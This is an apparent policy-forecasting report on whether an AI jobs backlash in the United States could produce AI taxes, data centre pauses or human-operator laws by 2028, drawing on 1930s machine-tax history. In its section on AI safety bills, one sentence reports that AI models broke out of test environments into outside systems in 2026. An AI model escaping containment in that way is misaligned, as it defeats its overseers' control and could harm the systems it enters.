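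In 1944, Fledderus and van Kleeck reported that people still feared mass unemployment would return once war orders stopped. They also described "priorities unemployment", which hit towns whose factories had few war contracts and could no longer get metal for civilian goods. But unemployment stayed low after the war, and nobody revived the machine tax on anything like the old scale.

### Which cause mattered most

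| Cause | When it began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' opposition | Before the crash | Demands for machine taxes grew for ten years |
| Campaign for machinery | 1933-34 | Ickler's plan in 1935, O'Mahoney's bill by 1940 |
| Official studies | 1936-37 | O'Mahoney's bill by 1940 |
| Keynesian spending | 1938 | O'Mahoney's bill by 1940 |
| War production | 1939-40 | Proposals faded rapidly after 1940 |

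The timing suggests that the war ended the demands, since it is the only one of the possible causes that came just before they collapsed. It also removed the unemployment behind them. A partial recovery had not been enough, since unemployment fell by more than ten percentage points between 1933 and 1937 and the demand for machine taxes continued.

Woirol puts more weight on ideas, including Keynesian analysis. Events in the early 1960s suggest he is partly right. When fear of automation returned, Congress responded with a retraining programme, a commission and, in 1964, a large tax cut, and hardly anyone in power considered a machine tax. So the war probably ended the anger, and Keynesian economics probably shaped the response when the anger returned. The business campaign and the official studies look much less important, although they may have kept some politicians from joining the movement.

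Falling unemployment is unlikely to weaken the backlash against AI much by the end of 2028. In eleven of the twelve recessions since 1948, unemployment was more than one percentage point lower two years after its peak. That is fast enough to remove much of the anger. But if unemployment began to rise in 2027, it would probably peak in late 2027 or 2028, and most of the recovery would come after the forecast period ends.

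A Keynesian recovery might also create fewer jobs than before. Suppose $100 million of extra sales once led an industry to hire 500 people, but with AI it needs only 300. The government would then need a stimulus two-thirds larger to create the same number of jobs. The stimulus would still work, but it would cost more and might fuel inflation before it reduced unemployment.

### The AI industry's money and offers

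AI companies can't easily repeat the 1930s campaign, because voters who have heard Dario Amodei's warnings will be slow to believe advertisements saying that AI creates jobs.

The AI industry has spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who prefer light national rules to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that favours stronger safeguards. Spending by the industry's political groups had little success in the 2026 midterms. Money tends to work best on subjects that voters ignore, because a candidate can then please a donor without losing votes. If layoffs made AI a leading issue, the same spending would probably have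 less influence.

AI companies have also offered policies. Anthropic's October 2025 paper on the economic effects of AI discussed policies ranging from training grants, suited to almost any scenario, to token taxes and public wealth funds for greater disruption. OpenAI's 2026 paper proposed a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day week at full pay. Members of Congress have put forward harsher versions of most of these ideas, including Bernie Sanders's public fund.

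Hall argues, with good reason, that offers from companies cannot settle the matter. A company can't bind its competitors, and it can withdraw a voluntary promise when profits fall. Nobody has bargained on behalf of the workers who would lose their jobs. An offer made when unemployment is 4 per cent is a poor guide to what voters will accept at 8 per cent. People who distrust the companies may also see an offer as a reason to ask for more.

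But an early offer can shape a later law. Congress usually writes laws in a hurry after a shock, and its staff use drafts that already exist. The Recovery Act, which absorbed the thirty-hour bill, gave trade associations much of what they had already been asking for. A token tax at a low rate or a small public fund could become law in a similar way. So the companies' papers should barely change the estimated chance that a backlash begins, but they should raise the chance that it ends in a mild law.

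### China, Trump and state laws

Competition with China is the nearest modern equivalent of the Second World War, and opponents of AI taxes already cite it. It could make people see AI as a good thing, as war production did for machine tools. But the war also gave the unemployed jobs in shipyards, arms factories and the armed forces. A race to build better AI models employs few people besides those building data centres. An accountant who has lost her job to AI may accept that America must stay ahead of China and still want the company that replaced her to pay for it.

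A real emergency could weaken the backlash. Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, the attacks of September 2001 and the pandemic each pushed most domestic disputes aside. Four such shocks in about 85 years suggest roughly a one in ten chance of another in any two-year period. But another shock might not protect technology companies, since the pandemic also put millions of people out of work.

The federal government could also weaken the backlash by blocking the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law, and lawsuits take time. A law overriding most state AI rules would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so the chance that Congress passes one by the end of 2028 is perhaps one in ten.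 Even if it did, towns would probably keep their power over land use, where opponents of data centres have been most successful.

Trump's position on AI has shifted, which makes his veto harder to forecast. In January 2026 he said that technology companies must pay their own way for electricity, a concession to people angry about their bills. In September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a hoax, according to the Associated Press. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, but later that month Bloomberg reported that he still opposed robust regulation. None of these remarks was about taxing AI to protect jobs. They suggest that he gives ground on specific complaints once they become popular but resists general rules. He would be more likely to sign extended jobless benefits, or to press companies for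 voluntary promises, than to sign a token tax.

### Economists then and now

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks that include large-scale job displacement. According to Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. By contrast, the most prominent scientists in America held a symposium in 1934 to deny that technology was eliminating jobs.

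Woirol lists the lack of support from economists among the machine taxers' handicaps, so the economists' change of position matters. A senator who proposes to tax AI can now cite respected economists on the danger and, in some cases, on the remedy. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) had already argued that American taxes favour capital over labour and may encourage too much automation. Acemoglu also signed the 2026 statement, calling for AI to be redirected to benefit workers.

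However, the statement does not endorse a tax. It calls for research and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". People who agree that something large is coming could sign it whether they favour retraining or a token tax. The statement therefore makes a backlash more respectable but does not give it a set of policies to demand.

Economists also have much better data than Kaplan had. Lichtenberg describes a dashboard, built by Erik Brynjolfsson with the payroll company ADP, that tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in close to real time. It shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year. Waiting for this data can't delay action for years, as waiting for a commission can, and the monthly figures could give a headline to anyone who wants to blame AI.

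But it is still hard to tell which job losses AI caused. Torsten Slok, the chief economist at Apollo Global Management, compared five measures of how exposed a job is to AI and found that they disagreed most about the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed making large employers report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. Anyone filling in that report would have to decide, as with Kaplan's nine men, how many of the job losses to attribute to AI. An employer who expected the reports to lead to a tax would have an incentive to attribute only one of the nine to it.

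## Estimating the effect on AI development

A backlash could outlast lobbying, official studies and an economic recovery, and produce a law, yet barely change AI development. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates for research (experiments to find better methods), training (the large computation that produces a model) and use (running the finished model for customers). Most of the measures likely to pass would affect use far more than research.

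### Whether restrictions slowed technology in the 1930s

American business adopted new technology quickly in the 1930s, the decade when people complained most about it. Field and his critics, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), disagree about whether that decade had the century's fastest productivity growth, but they agree that technology advanced.

The restrictions could have done harm even though growth was fast, because the damage would not show in a national average. If limits on machinery covered a tenth of the economy and set that part back by a full year of progress, worth 2.5 per cent, national output in 1941 would have been 0.25 per cent lower. Nobody could detect a loss that small, because Field's own estimates of annual growth differ by half a percentage point, which adds up to about 6 per cent over twelve years.

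The NRA codes are the best place to look for local damage, since some limited machinery directly. The steel code forbade companies to start building new blast furnaces or new open-hearth or Bessemer capacity (Taylor and Klein 2008, *An Anatomy of a Cartel*). The index to the Senate Finance Committee's *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* also lists a limit on new machinery for alloy castings. But steelmakers were using only about a third of their capacity in 1933, so few would have built a furnace anyway.

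The National Recovery Administration's *Amendments to Code of Fair Competition for the Cotton Textile Industry* (1933) let the industry's own committee recommend that mills obtain a certificate before adding machinery. A mill that replaced old looms with a similar number of new ones was exempt. If the new looms were 30 per cent faster, the mill could weave 30 per cent more cloth an hour without a certificate. Because the certificates could limit the number of machines but not their quality, a mill that wanted to grow had a reason to buy better ones.

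The codes also lost their force early. Hausman (2021), in *Planning on the Potomac*, reports that only some industries used them to restrict output, and that their effect peaked in the autumn of 1933 and the winter of 1934. Taylor and Klein explain the collapse with a simple model, in which a firm obeys its code as long as

*C* − *k* ≥ *D* − *pB* − *qF*

Here *C* is the firm's profit when every firm obeys, and *k* is the cost of complying, mainly higher wages. *D* is its profit if it cheats while the others obey. *B* is the business it would lose without the Blue Eagle, the emblem that obedient firms displayed and the government urged shoppers to look for. *F* is the loss from a fine or prison, and *p* and *q* are the firm's guesses at the chance of each penalty.

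Suppose a firm would make $7,000 by obeying, after $3,000 in compliance costs, and $12,000 by cheating. Losing the emblem would cost it $8,000 and the fine $2,000. If the firm expects a 60 per cent chance of each penalty, cheating is worth $6,000, so it obeys. If it expects a 10 per cent chance of each, cheating is worth $11,000, so it cheats.

Compliance with the National Recovery Administration's codes broke down in the spring of 1934, a year before the Supreme Court struck them down, so their limits on machinery had real force for perhaps nine months. The law had not changed, but firms had learned how rarely the government punished anyone. The maximum fine was $500 a day, equal to 1,250 hours of work at 40 cents an hour, but the Administration itself could only take away a firm's emblem.

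Two longer-lasting restrictions had different effects. The 1937 contract that kept firemen on diesel locomotives barely slowed the switch to diesel. Diesels saved so much on fuel and repairs that by 1960 American railways had replaced nearly all their steam engines, even though they still paid firemen to ride on the new ones. Germany's ban on cigar machines held the cigar industry back, but it barred the machine itself and lasted over twenty years.

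### Pecan shellers and the minimum wage

Some New Deal measures helped machines to replace workers, the opposite of their intended effect. The clearest case comes from San Antonio, Texas, a centre of the pecan trade. According to Gower's *Unintended Consequences*, one local firm was mechanising its shelling in the 1920s, but the Southern Pecan Shelling Company, a competitor that arrived in 1926, hired large numbers of people to shell by hand because labour in the city's poor Mexican American districts was so cheap. In the 1930s these workers usually earned less than $2 a week, or less than 4 cents an hour for a 50-hour week.

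Thousands of shellers walked out in January 1938 over a pay cut of a cent a pound. The police used tear gas and arrested hundreds, and after 37 days the strikers agreed to arbitration. That October the Fair Labor Standards Act set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, about six times what many shellers had been making.

The shelling companies closed immediately. The union joined Southern in asking for an exemption, and when the government refused, they asked for a wage of 15 cents an hour while workers learned to run machines. The Labor Department turned that down in January 1939. By March Southern had mechanised and was employing 1,800 shellers. Three months later it had about 800, and by 1941 about 600. Many of the skilled workers who stayed earned two or three times their old pay, but about 10,000 people lost their jobs for good.

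This case is extreme because the machines already existed and the law raised the price of labour sixfold in a day, whereas most workers covered by the Act already earned more than 25 cents. Southern had chosen hand labour only because it was so cheap, so the wartime shortage of workers might have brought the machines back a few years later anyway.

### Farm payments and tractors

The farm programme had a similar result, but it did so by paying landowners. From 1933 the Agricultural Adjustment Act (AAA) paid farmers to plant less so that crop prices would rise. In the cotton South, sharecroppers farmed much of the land in return for part of the crop. Landlords kept them all year because no machine could yet pick the cotton at harvest. A tractor saved labour only before the harvest, when the sharecroppers were on the farm anyway.

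The economic historian Warren Whatley argued in *Labor for the Picking* (1983) that the AAA and the Depression together broke this arrangement. The AAA's payments made rights to land more valuable without guaranteeing tenants a share, and pickers became easier to find at harvest. Landlords could then replace sharecroppers and mules with machinery and hired hands. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Agricultural Initiatives*, the president of the Oklahoma Tenant Farmers' Union complained that large farmers bought tractors with the money and forced their tenants off the land. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Agricultural Adjustment Act* describes Georgia landowners doing the same.

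The share of American farms with a tractor rose from 16.8 per cent in 1930 to 32.4 per cent in 1940. *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005) compares counties that received different amounts of federal money. The draft concludes that crop payments, farm loans, and public works and relief all encouraged farmers to buy tractors, but the estimate for crop payments is the least precise.

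They also give arguments against blaming the payments. Tractors were improving quickly in the 1930s and would have spread anyway. Lee Alston, another economic historian, argued that a landlord could keep the government's money without evicting anyone, by making a desperate sharecropper accept a smaller share. Alston thought cheaper federal loans did more to spread tractors.

There is stronger evidence that the programme displaced sharecroppers. *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (2013) finds that it played a significant role, although the AAA contracts forbade landlords to displace them. This rule failed partly because local committees of producers helped to run the programme, and few sharecroppers had anyone to enforce the rule for them. Railway workers, whose job floor Congress passed in the same year as the AAA, had unions to enforce it.

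Some proposals for AI carry the same risks. A 32-hour week at full weekly pay would make labour more expensive, as would a higher payroll tax to fund jobless benefits. A federal grant to help employers adopt AI and retrain their staff could repeat the farm programme's mistake if employers kept the money after dismissing the staff.

### Where each kind of law would slow AI

| Measure | What it slows most | What it hardly slows | How firms can avoid it |
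|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Use that is barely worth its cost | Research and training | Run open-weight models on their own machines |
| Data centre limits | Training and use, by making computing scarce | Research that needs little computing | Build in another state or country |
| Human-operator rules | Use in one trade | AI in every other trade | Operate elsewhere, or have one person oversee many machines |
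| Compliance costs | New and small firms | The largest laboratories | Stay below the size at which the law applies |

### A token tax on an automated task

Suppose a shop pays $25 an hour, including payroll tax, for someone to answer customers' emails. Each email takes six minutes, so it costs $2.50 to answer. An AI system uses 10 cents of tokens per email. The shop also spends 40 cents an email on software and supervision, and a person has to answer one email in ten from scratch, which adds an average of 25 cents. The AI company passes the whole tax on to the shop.

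| Tax on tokens | Tokens per email | Other costs | Total with AI | Total with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.10 | $0.65 | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| 3 per cent | $0.103 | $0.65 | $0.753 | $2.50 |
| 10 per cent | $0.11 | $0.65 | $0.76 | $2.50 |
| 100 per cent | $0.20 | $0.65 | $0.85 | $2.50 |
| 1,750 per cent | $1.85 | $0.65 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Greg Casar's starting tax rate of 3 per cent on AI revenue would add three-tenths of a cent per email. The tax would have to reach 1,750 per cent before the shop had no financial reason to prefer the AI. A 32-hour week would raise the person's cost by a quarter, to about $3.13 an email, but it would do little extra harm here because the shop already had enough reason to switch.

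Like O'Mahoney's labour differential tax, both kinds of measure matter mainly when the two costs are close. A token tax would also discourage uses that don't replace any workers, such as generating fifty versions of a picture to choose one.

Falling prices would soon offset a modest tax. If the price of a given quality of answer halves every year, buyers would reach any given price about two weeks later with a 3 per cent tax, and about seven weeks later with a 10 per cent tax.

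The tax would affect research only indirectly, because laboratories do not sell the tokens they use in their own experiments. If competition kept a laboratory from raising prices, the tax would come out of its revenue. If it spent half its revenue on research and took the entire cost of a 3 per cent tax out of that budget, it would have 6 per cent less for research. Laboratories already lose money, so investors might cover the difference.

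The tax could still change the direction of research a little, since buyers would prefer models that finish a job in fewer tokens.

### Estimates of blocked and delayed data centres

Limits on data centres are the only channel with running totals. Most come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. It counts data centre projects that were stopped or delayed after meeting local opposition.

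Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* reported that over two years, opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed projects worth $46 billion. Later totals combine the two. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported at least 75 projects blocked or delayed in three months, and Fortune (2026) noted that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 to 833 since the end of 2025. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives the total for 2025, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives the estimate for the third.

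| Period | Projects | Value | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier two-year period | – | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| All of 2025 | – | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July to September 2026 | – | $64 billion | Planned investment halted |

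The last figure may not use the same definition as the others. If it does, the value of disrupted projects halved after the first quarter and then stayed about level, even though cancellations doubled. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first quarter would have expected far higher values.

These totals are a much better measure of the strength of local opposition than of lost computing power. In the one period for which Data Center Watch separated the outcomes, opponents had blocked only 28 per cent of the total by value. The same share of the $130 billion would be about $37 billion. Developers often look at several sites for one data centre, so dropping one site may matter little to them. Some projects would have failed anyway for lack of electricity, customers or finance. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reports that developers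 have begun to fight back and have won some cases.

The counts could also be too low, because a developer who avoids a hostile county never applies there and so never appears in them.

The campus planned for Janesville, Wisconsin, would cost about $10 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity. At that rough rate, $130 billion would buy 13 gigawatts and $37 billion would buy less than 4. If the announced prices include chips, which cost far more than the buildings, the capacity is several times smaller.

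The effect on AI development depends mainly on how far the whole construction programme falls behind, which is roughly the share of planned capacity that opponents affect multiplied by the average delay. Suppose 28 per cent of the affected capacity has to move to a new site and opens two years late, and the rest opens six months late. The average delay is then about 11 months. If opponents affected a third of planned capacity, which is a high guess, the programme would run less than four months behind. If they affected a tenth, it would run about five weeks behind.

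Training would probably fall behind by less. A company short of computing power can limit free users to protect its largest training runs. Training also doesn't need to be near customers, so a developer can move it to a remote site or a friendlier state. Only a national pause would close off every state, and Congress is very unlikely to pass one.

### Rules that keep a person in the job

A law requiring a human operator in a self-driving truck would discourage that use of AI much more than any token tax before Congress. Suppose an ordinary truck costs $2.25 a mile to run, of which 90 cents goes to the driver, and self-driving equipment adds 30 cents. The equipment would save 60 cents a mile if it replaced the driver, but would add 30 cents a mile if the law kept the driver on board. A haulier would then buy it only for some other advantage, such as fewer crashes, much as the railways bought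 diesels to save fuel.

A state law requiring an operator in the cab affects only trucking in that state. A truck company can run driverless routes in Texas and keep collecting data in California with an operator on board. If several large states kept such laws for decades, as some kept full-crew laws, investors would have less reason to fund driverless trucks, and engineers might turn to systems that help drivers.

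Rules for professionals are easier to satisfy on paper. Under California's rule for health insurers, for example, one clinician could approve hundreds of AI-drafted refusals a day, and most of the other clinicians would lose their jobs.

### Compliance costs and large firms

Audits, reports and legal advice cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If a law added $2 million a year in such costs, a laboratory with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on them. A start-up with $10 million would spend 20 per cent, and might sell itself to the laboratory to avoid the expense.

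The NRA codes show how far existing firms can turn rules to their advantage. Trade associations that already represented the mills made up the committee that could ask for certificates on new cotton machinery. The pencil makers' code gave new factories no share of sales.

Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting firms below a certain size, as Bernie Sanders's bill does. Companies can then stay under the threshold, for example by building products on someone else's model. So compliance costs would probably reduce the number of companies developing AI without slowing the leaders much. Safety laws for the most advanced models could have the same effect, although their sponsors are mostly worried about risks other than job loss.

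### Moving abroad and keeping models in-house

Senator Mike Rounds's warning that a taxed AI industry "goes elsewhere" is true of only some measures. A company can escape American limits on data centres by training its models in Canada or the Gulf, but this doesn't let it escape a tax on sales to American customers, provided the government can collect from foreign sellers. Moving is also slow, because a new site needs chips, electricity and permits. Strict local limits would plausibly push some computing abroad over several years, while most of the researchers stay where they are.

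If taxes, lawsuits or public anger made a new model unprofitable to release, its developer could also keep it for its own engineers and sell last year's model to everyone else. Customers would wait longer for better AI, but research might speed up because chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead.

A laboratory that already loses money needs sales to persuade investors to pay for the next model, so it could hold back its best work for some months but probably not for years. During that time, outsiders could mistake a gap between releases for a slowdown in research. Chip purchases, electricity use and research hiring would be better evidence of the pace of development than launch dates.

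## A worked forecast for the United States to the end of 2028

Starting estimates taken from the 1930s need correcting before being combined into a forecast, because the country has changed. Some changes make a measure more likely, some make it less likely, and a few do both.

### How the country differs from the 1930s

In the 1930s people lost their jobs in a slump that also ruined many employers, whereas AI might remove jobs while output grows. Andrew Hall argues in Free Systems that the New Deal was possible partly because the financial elite had suffered along with the farmers and the unemployed. Voters in an AI boom would see a few people getting much richer while they were shut out. That makes demands to tax AI companies or take a share of them more likely, but it makes longer unemployment benefits less likely, because Congress has usually waited for a recession before extending them.

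Office workers may lose their jobs first. Hall cites figures from Anthropic that put programmers, customer-service staff and data-entry workers among the most exposed. Five states account for about half of American use of Anthropic's Claude models but have 38 per cent of the working-age population. Programmers are more likely than the pecan shellers of 1938 to vote, donate and know a congressman, which raises the chance of bills and hearings. But if the losses fall mainly on Democratic cities, Republican senators will have less reason to respond, so the chance of a law barely changes. Hall doubts that office workers will lose their jobs first, because complex jobs combine many tasks and are harder to automate completely.

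Unions are weaker now than in the 1930s, which lowers the chance of a shorter working week more than the chance of any other outcome. The thirty-hour bill came from the American Federation of Labor. About one in ten non-farm workers belonged to a union in 1933 and more than one in four by 1940, compared with about 6 per cent of private-sector workers now. The Teamsters and some professional associations can still influence a state legislature, so the estimate for state laws needs little correction.

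Someone who lost a factory job in 1931 had no federal unemployment insurance. Today's unemployment insurance system lowers the pressure for radical measures, and it makes absorption easier because Congress can lengthen an existing benefit with a short bill.

AI and news about it also spread faster than the dial telephone did. This speed shortens the early lags considerably, as the tax plans of 2026 showed, but it has shortened the later stages much less. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

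The presidential election of November 2028 should produce more proposals and more votes staged for the campaign. It should also make compromise harder, since each party will want to keep the issue to campaign on. Most of the election's effect on the law will come too late for this forecast, because the new Congress meets on 3 January 2029 and the new president takes office on 20 January. In 1933 a change of president got the big measures moving, so a forecast to the end of 2029 would need noticeably higher numbers.

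### Bills about AI safety

Many complaints about AI have nothing to do with jobs. People who opposed machines in the 1930s feared unemployment, and nobody in Congress worried about losing control of the machines. In 2026 AI models broke out of test environments and into outside computer systems, and by December three serious bills to regulate the most advanced models were before Congress.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

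| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

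The July version of the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill no longer tried to override state rules, and it lost Obernolte's formal support. Three more bills were under discussion in September, including Senator John Kennedy's for an AI "kill switch" and one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

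The SAFE AI Act could affect AI development more than any measure about jobs. It would let a federal testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Unlike a token tax, such a limit would apply directly to research. Most of the Act would take 18 months to come into force, so even if it passed in mid-2027, it would have little effect before 2029.

Safety bills also compete with job bills for committee time, though they could help them. Sara Jacobs sponsors both the SAFE AI Act and the token tax that Rep. Greg Casar announced in August. A must-pass safety bill could also include a small levy to fund its regulator.

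In the author's judgement, there is perhaps a one in five chance that a law letting the government block a model's release passes by the end of 2028. The White House has already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so President Trump might sign a version of it. Such a law should not count as evidence of a backlash over jobs.

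### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will have 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44 and about 259 House seats to 176, according to *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026). Their House majority is their largest since the 1992 election, according to *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (Associated Press, 2026). The table shows how many votes each kind of bill needs if every member votes.

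| Route to becoming law | Senate votes | Republicans needed | House votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill that the president signs | 51 | 0 | 218 | 0 |
| Ordinary bill that the president signs | 60 to end debate | 4 | 218 | 0 |
| Any bill passed over a veto | 67 | 11 | 290 | 31 |

The Senate's 60-vote rule will probably survive. Chuck Schumer kept the Democratic leadership on 1 December by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish the rule (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*). Democrats could still pass a tax in a budget bill, though, even if five of their own senators voted against it.

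They would then need Trump's signature. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that the budget route was likely to be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool". Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute expects Democrats to pass some popular bills knowing Trump will veto them. Binder also thinks a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might win a dozen, which suggests longer jobless benefits will either pass comfortably or not get a vote.

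The new committee chairs can call hearings without anyone's permission, so the chance of at least one hearing on taxing AI by the end of 2028 is about nine in ten.

### Three paths for unemployment

The forecast depends on the highest monthly unemployment rate from December 2026 to June 2028, using the figures the government first reports. Stopping in June leaves Congress six months to act, since a jump in unemployment in November 2028 could not produce a law by December.

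| Path | Highest rate | Probability (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5.0 per cent | 70% |
| Middle | 5.0 to 6.0 per cent | 20% |
| High | Above 6.0 per cent | 10% |

The unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, so the high path, which begins above 6 per cent, requires a rise of almost exactly Hall's two-point threshold. Rises of that size have begun in about 15 per cent of years since 1948. They usually take about a year, so one that pushed the rate above 6 per cent by June 2028 would probably have to start by about the middle of 2027. At 15 per cent a year, the chance of one starting in the seven months from November 2026 is about 9 per cent. Adding a little for AI brings the probability of the high path to 10 per cent.

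The 20 per cent probability for the middle path is a looser guess. It covers mild recessions, recessions that start late in 2027, and a slow rise as firms stop hiring. Payrolls shrank slightly in November 2026, which is a reason not to set the probability lower.

### The five outcomes

Each outcome must happen between 5 December 2026 and 31 December 2028.

| Outcome | What counts | What does not count |
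|---|---|---|
| AI tax | A federal law taxing AI tokens, AI revenue, AI companies' stock or the replacement of workers by machines | Ending a tax break, a tax on data centres alone, or a tariff on chips |
| Shorter week | A federal law lowering the overtime threshold below 40 hours for most covered workers | Subsidies for employers who shorten hours |
| AI-linked benefits | A federal law adding weeks of jobless benefits that names AI, automation or technological change | An ordinary extension in a recession |
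| Data centre pauses | Statewide halts on large new data centres, of six months or more, in at least two states besides New York | Local bans, and renewals in New York |
| Human-operator law | At least one more state requires a person in heavy self-driving trucks | A regulator's temporary rule |

The definition of an AI tax used here excludes chip tariffs, which are on Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes, because otherwise a trade dispute could make the forecast come true. It also excludes the excise on data centre operators in the Senate Finance Committee's October package, although that excise would raise money for displaced workers. Mark Kelly's bill is borderline. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes it as drawing on technology companies' profits, so it would count only if the final text singled out AI.

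### Estimating each outcome

An AI tax has to pass Congress and then get past the president, so the two steps are easier to estimate separately. The figures in this table are the author's judgement, except for the last column, which multiplies the first two.

| Path | Congress passes a tax | It becomes law if passed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Middle | 30% | about 17% | 5% |
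| High | 40% | 20% | 8% |

The 8 per cent is an average of two cases. The chance of a tax is about 10 per cent if people blame AI for high unemployment and about 5 per cent if they blame something else. With a 60 per cent chance that they blame AI, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Weighted over the three paths, there is about a 24 per cent chance that both chambers pass a tax and a 4 per cent chance that it becomes law. The thirty-hour bill never passed both chambers, so an AI tax could get further than that bill did and still not become law.

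The estimated chance of a shorter-week law is 0.5 per cent on the low path, 1 per cent on the middle path and 2 per cent on the high path. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, and the unions that might demand it have been asking for other things.

The chance of any extension of jobless benefits is about 5 per cent on the low path, 30 on the middle path and 75 on the high path. Trump signed an extension in 2020, so a Democratic Congress and a Republican president could probably agree on one in a real recession. In calmer conditions, his administration is trying to tighten the requirements for claiming benefits. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in November, would require claimants to complete at least five job-search activities a week.

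Most extensions since the war have only added weeks. About a third of those passed on the middle or high path might mention AI, because Ron Wyden's draft already does and Schumer is one of its sponsors. On the low path the share would be about 60 per cent, since without a recession the main reason to pass a law would be AI. The chance of an extension that mentions AI is therefore 3 per cent on the low path, 10 per cent on the middle path and 25 per cent on the high path.

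Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a pause of up to a year on large data centres on 14 July 2026. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country and stopped $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Hochul cited the environment and the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Her order shows that a governor can sometimes act without the legislature.

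| State | Chance of a pause by the end of 2028 (author's judgement) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | 65% | The legislature passed a pause in 2026, and the next governor wants one |
| Georgia | 25% | The governor-elect has called for one |
| Texas | 10% | The governor-elect wants one, but would probably need the legislature |
| One of the other 46 | 40% | Broad public support, and New York's example |

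If these four chances are independent, the probability that no further state acts is 0.35 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 14 per cent, so the chance of at least one more is 86 per cent. Maine's bill alone would support an estimate of three in four. The probability of exactly one more state is 42 per cent, and of two or more, 44 per cent. Treating 46 states as one is crude and probably makes the estimate a little low. Unemployment matters less here than in the benefits forecast. On the high path the chance falls to about 40 per cent, because governors would hesitate to stop construction work in a slump.

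The estimate for a human-operator law starts at 40 per cent, mostly because California is about to change governors. It rises to 45 per cent on the middle path. On the high path it is 60 per cent if people blame AI and 45 per cent if they don't, which gives a weighted average of 54 per cent.

### Combining the estimates

The overall chance of each outcome is the chance on each path multiplied by the probability of that path, added up:

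*P*(law) = sum of *P*(law given path) × *P*(path)

For the AI tax, this is 0.70 × 3 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.10 × 8 = 3.9 per cent.

| Outcome | Low path (70%) | Middle path (20%) | High path (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tax | 3% | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Shorter week | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| AI-linked benefits | 3% | 10% | 25% | 7% |
| Data centre pauses in two more states | 44% | 44% | 40% | 44% |
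| Human-operator law | 40% | 45% | 54% | 42% |

The two likely outcomes are both state measures, and neither needs unemployment to rise. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
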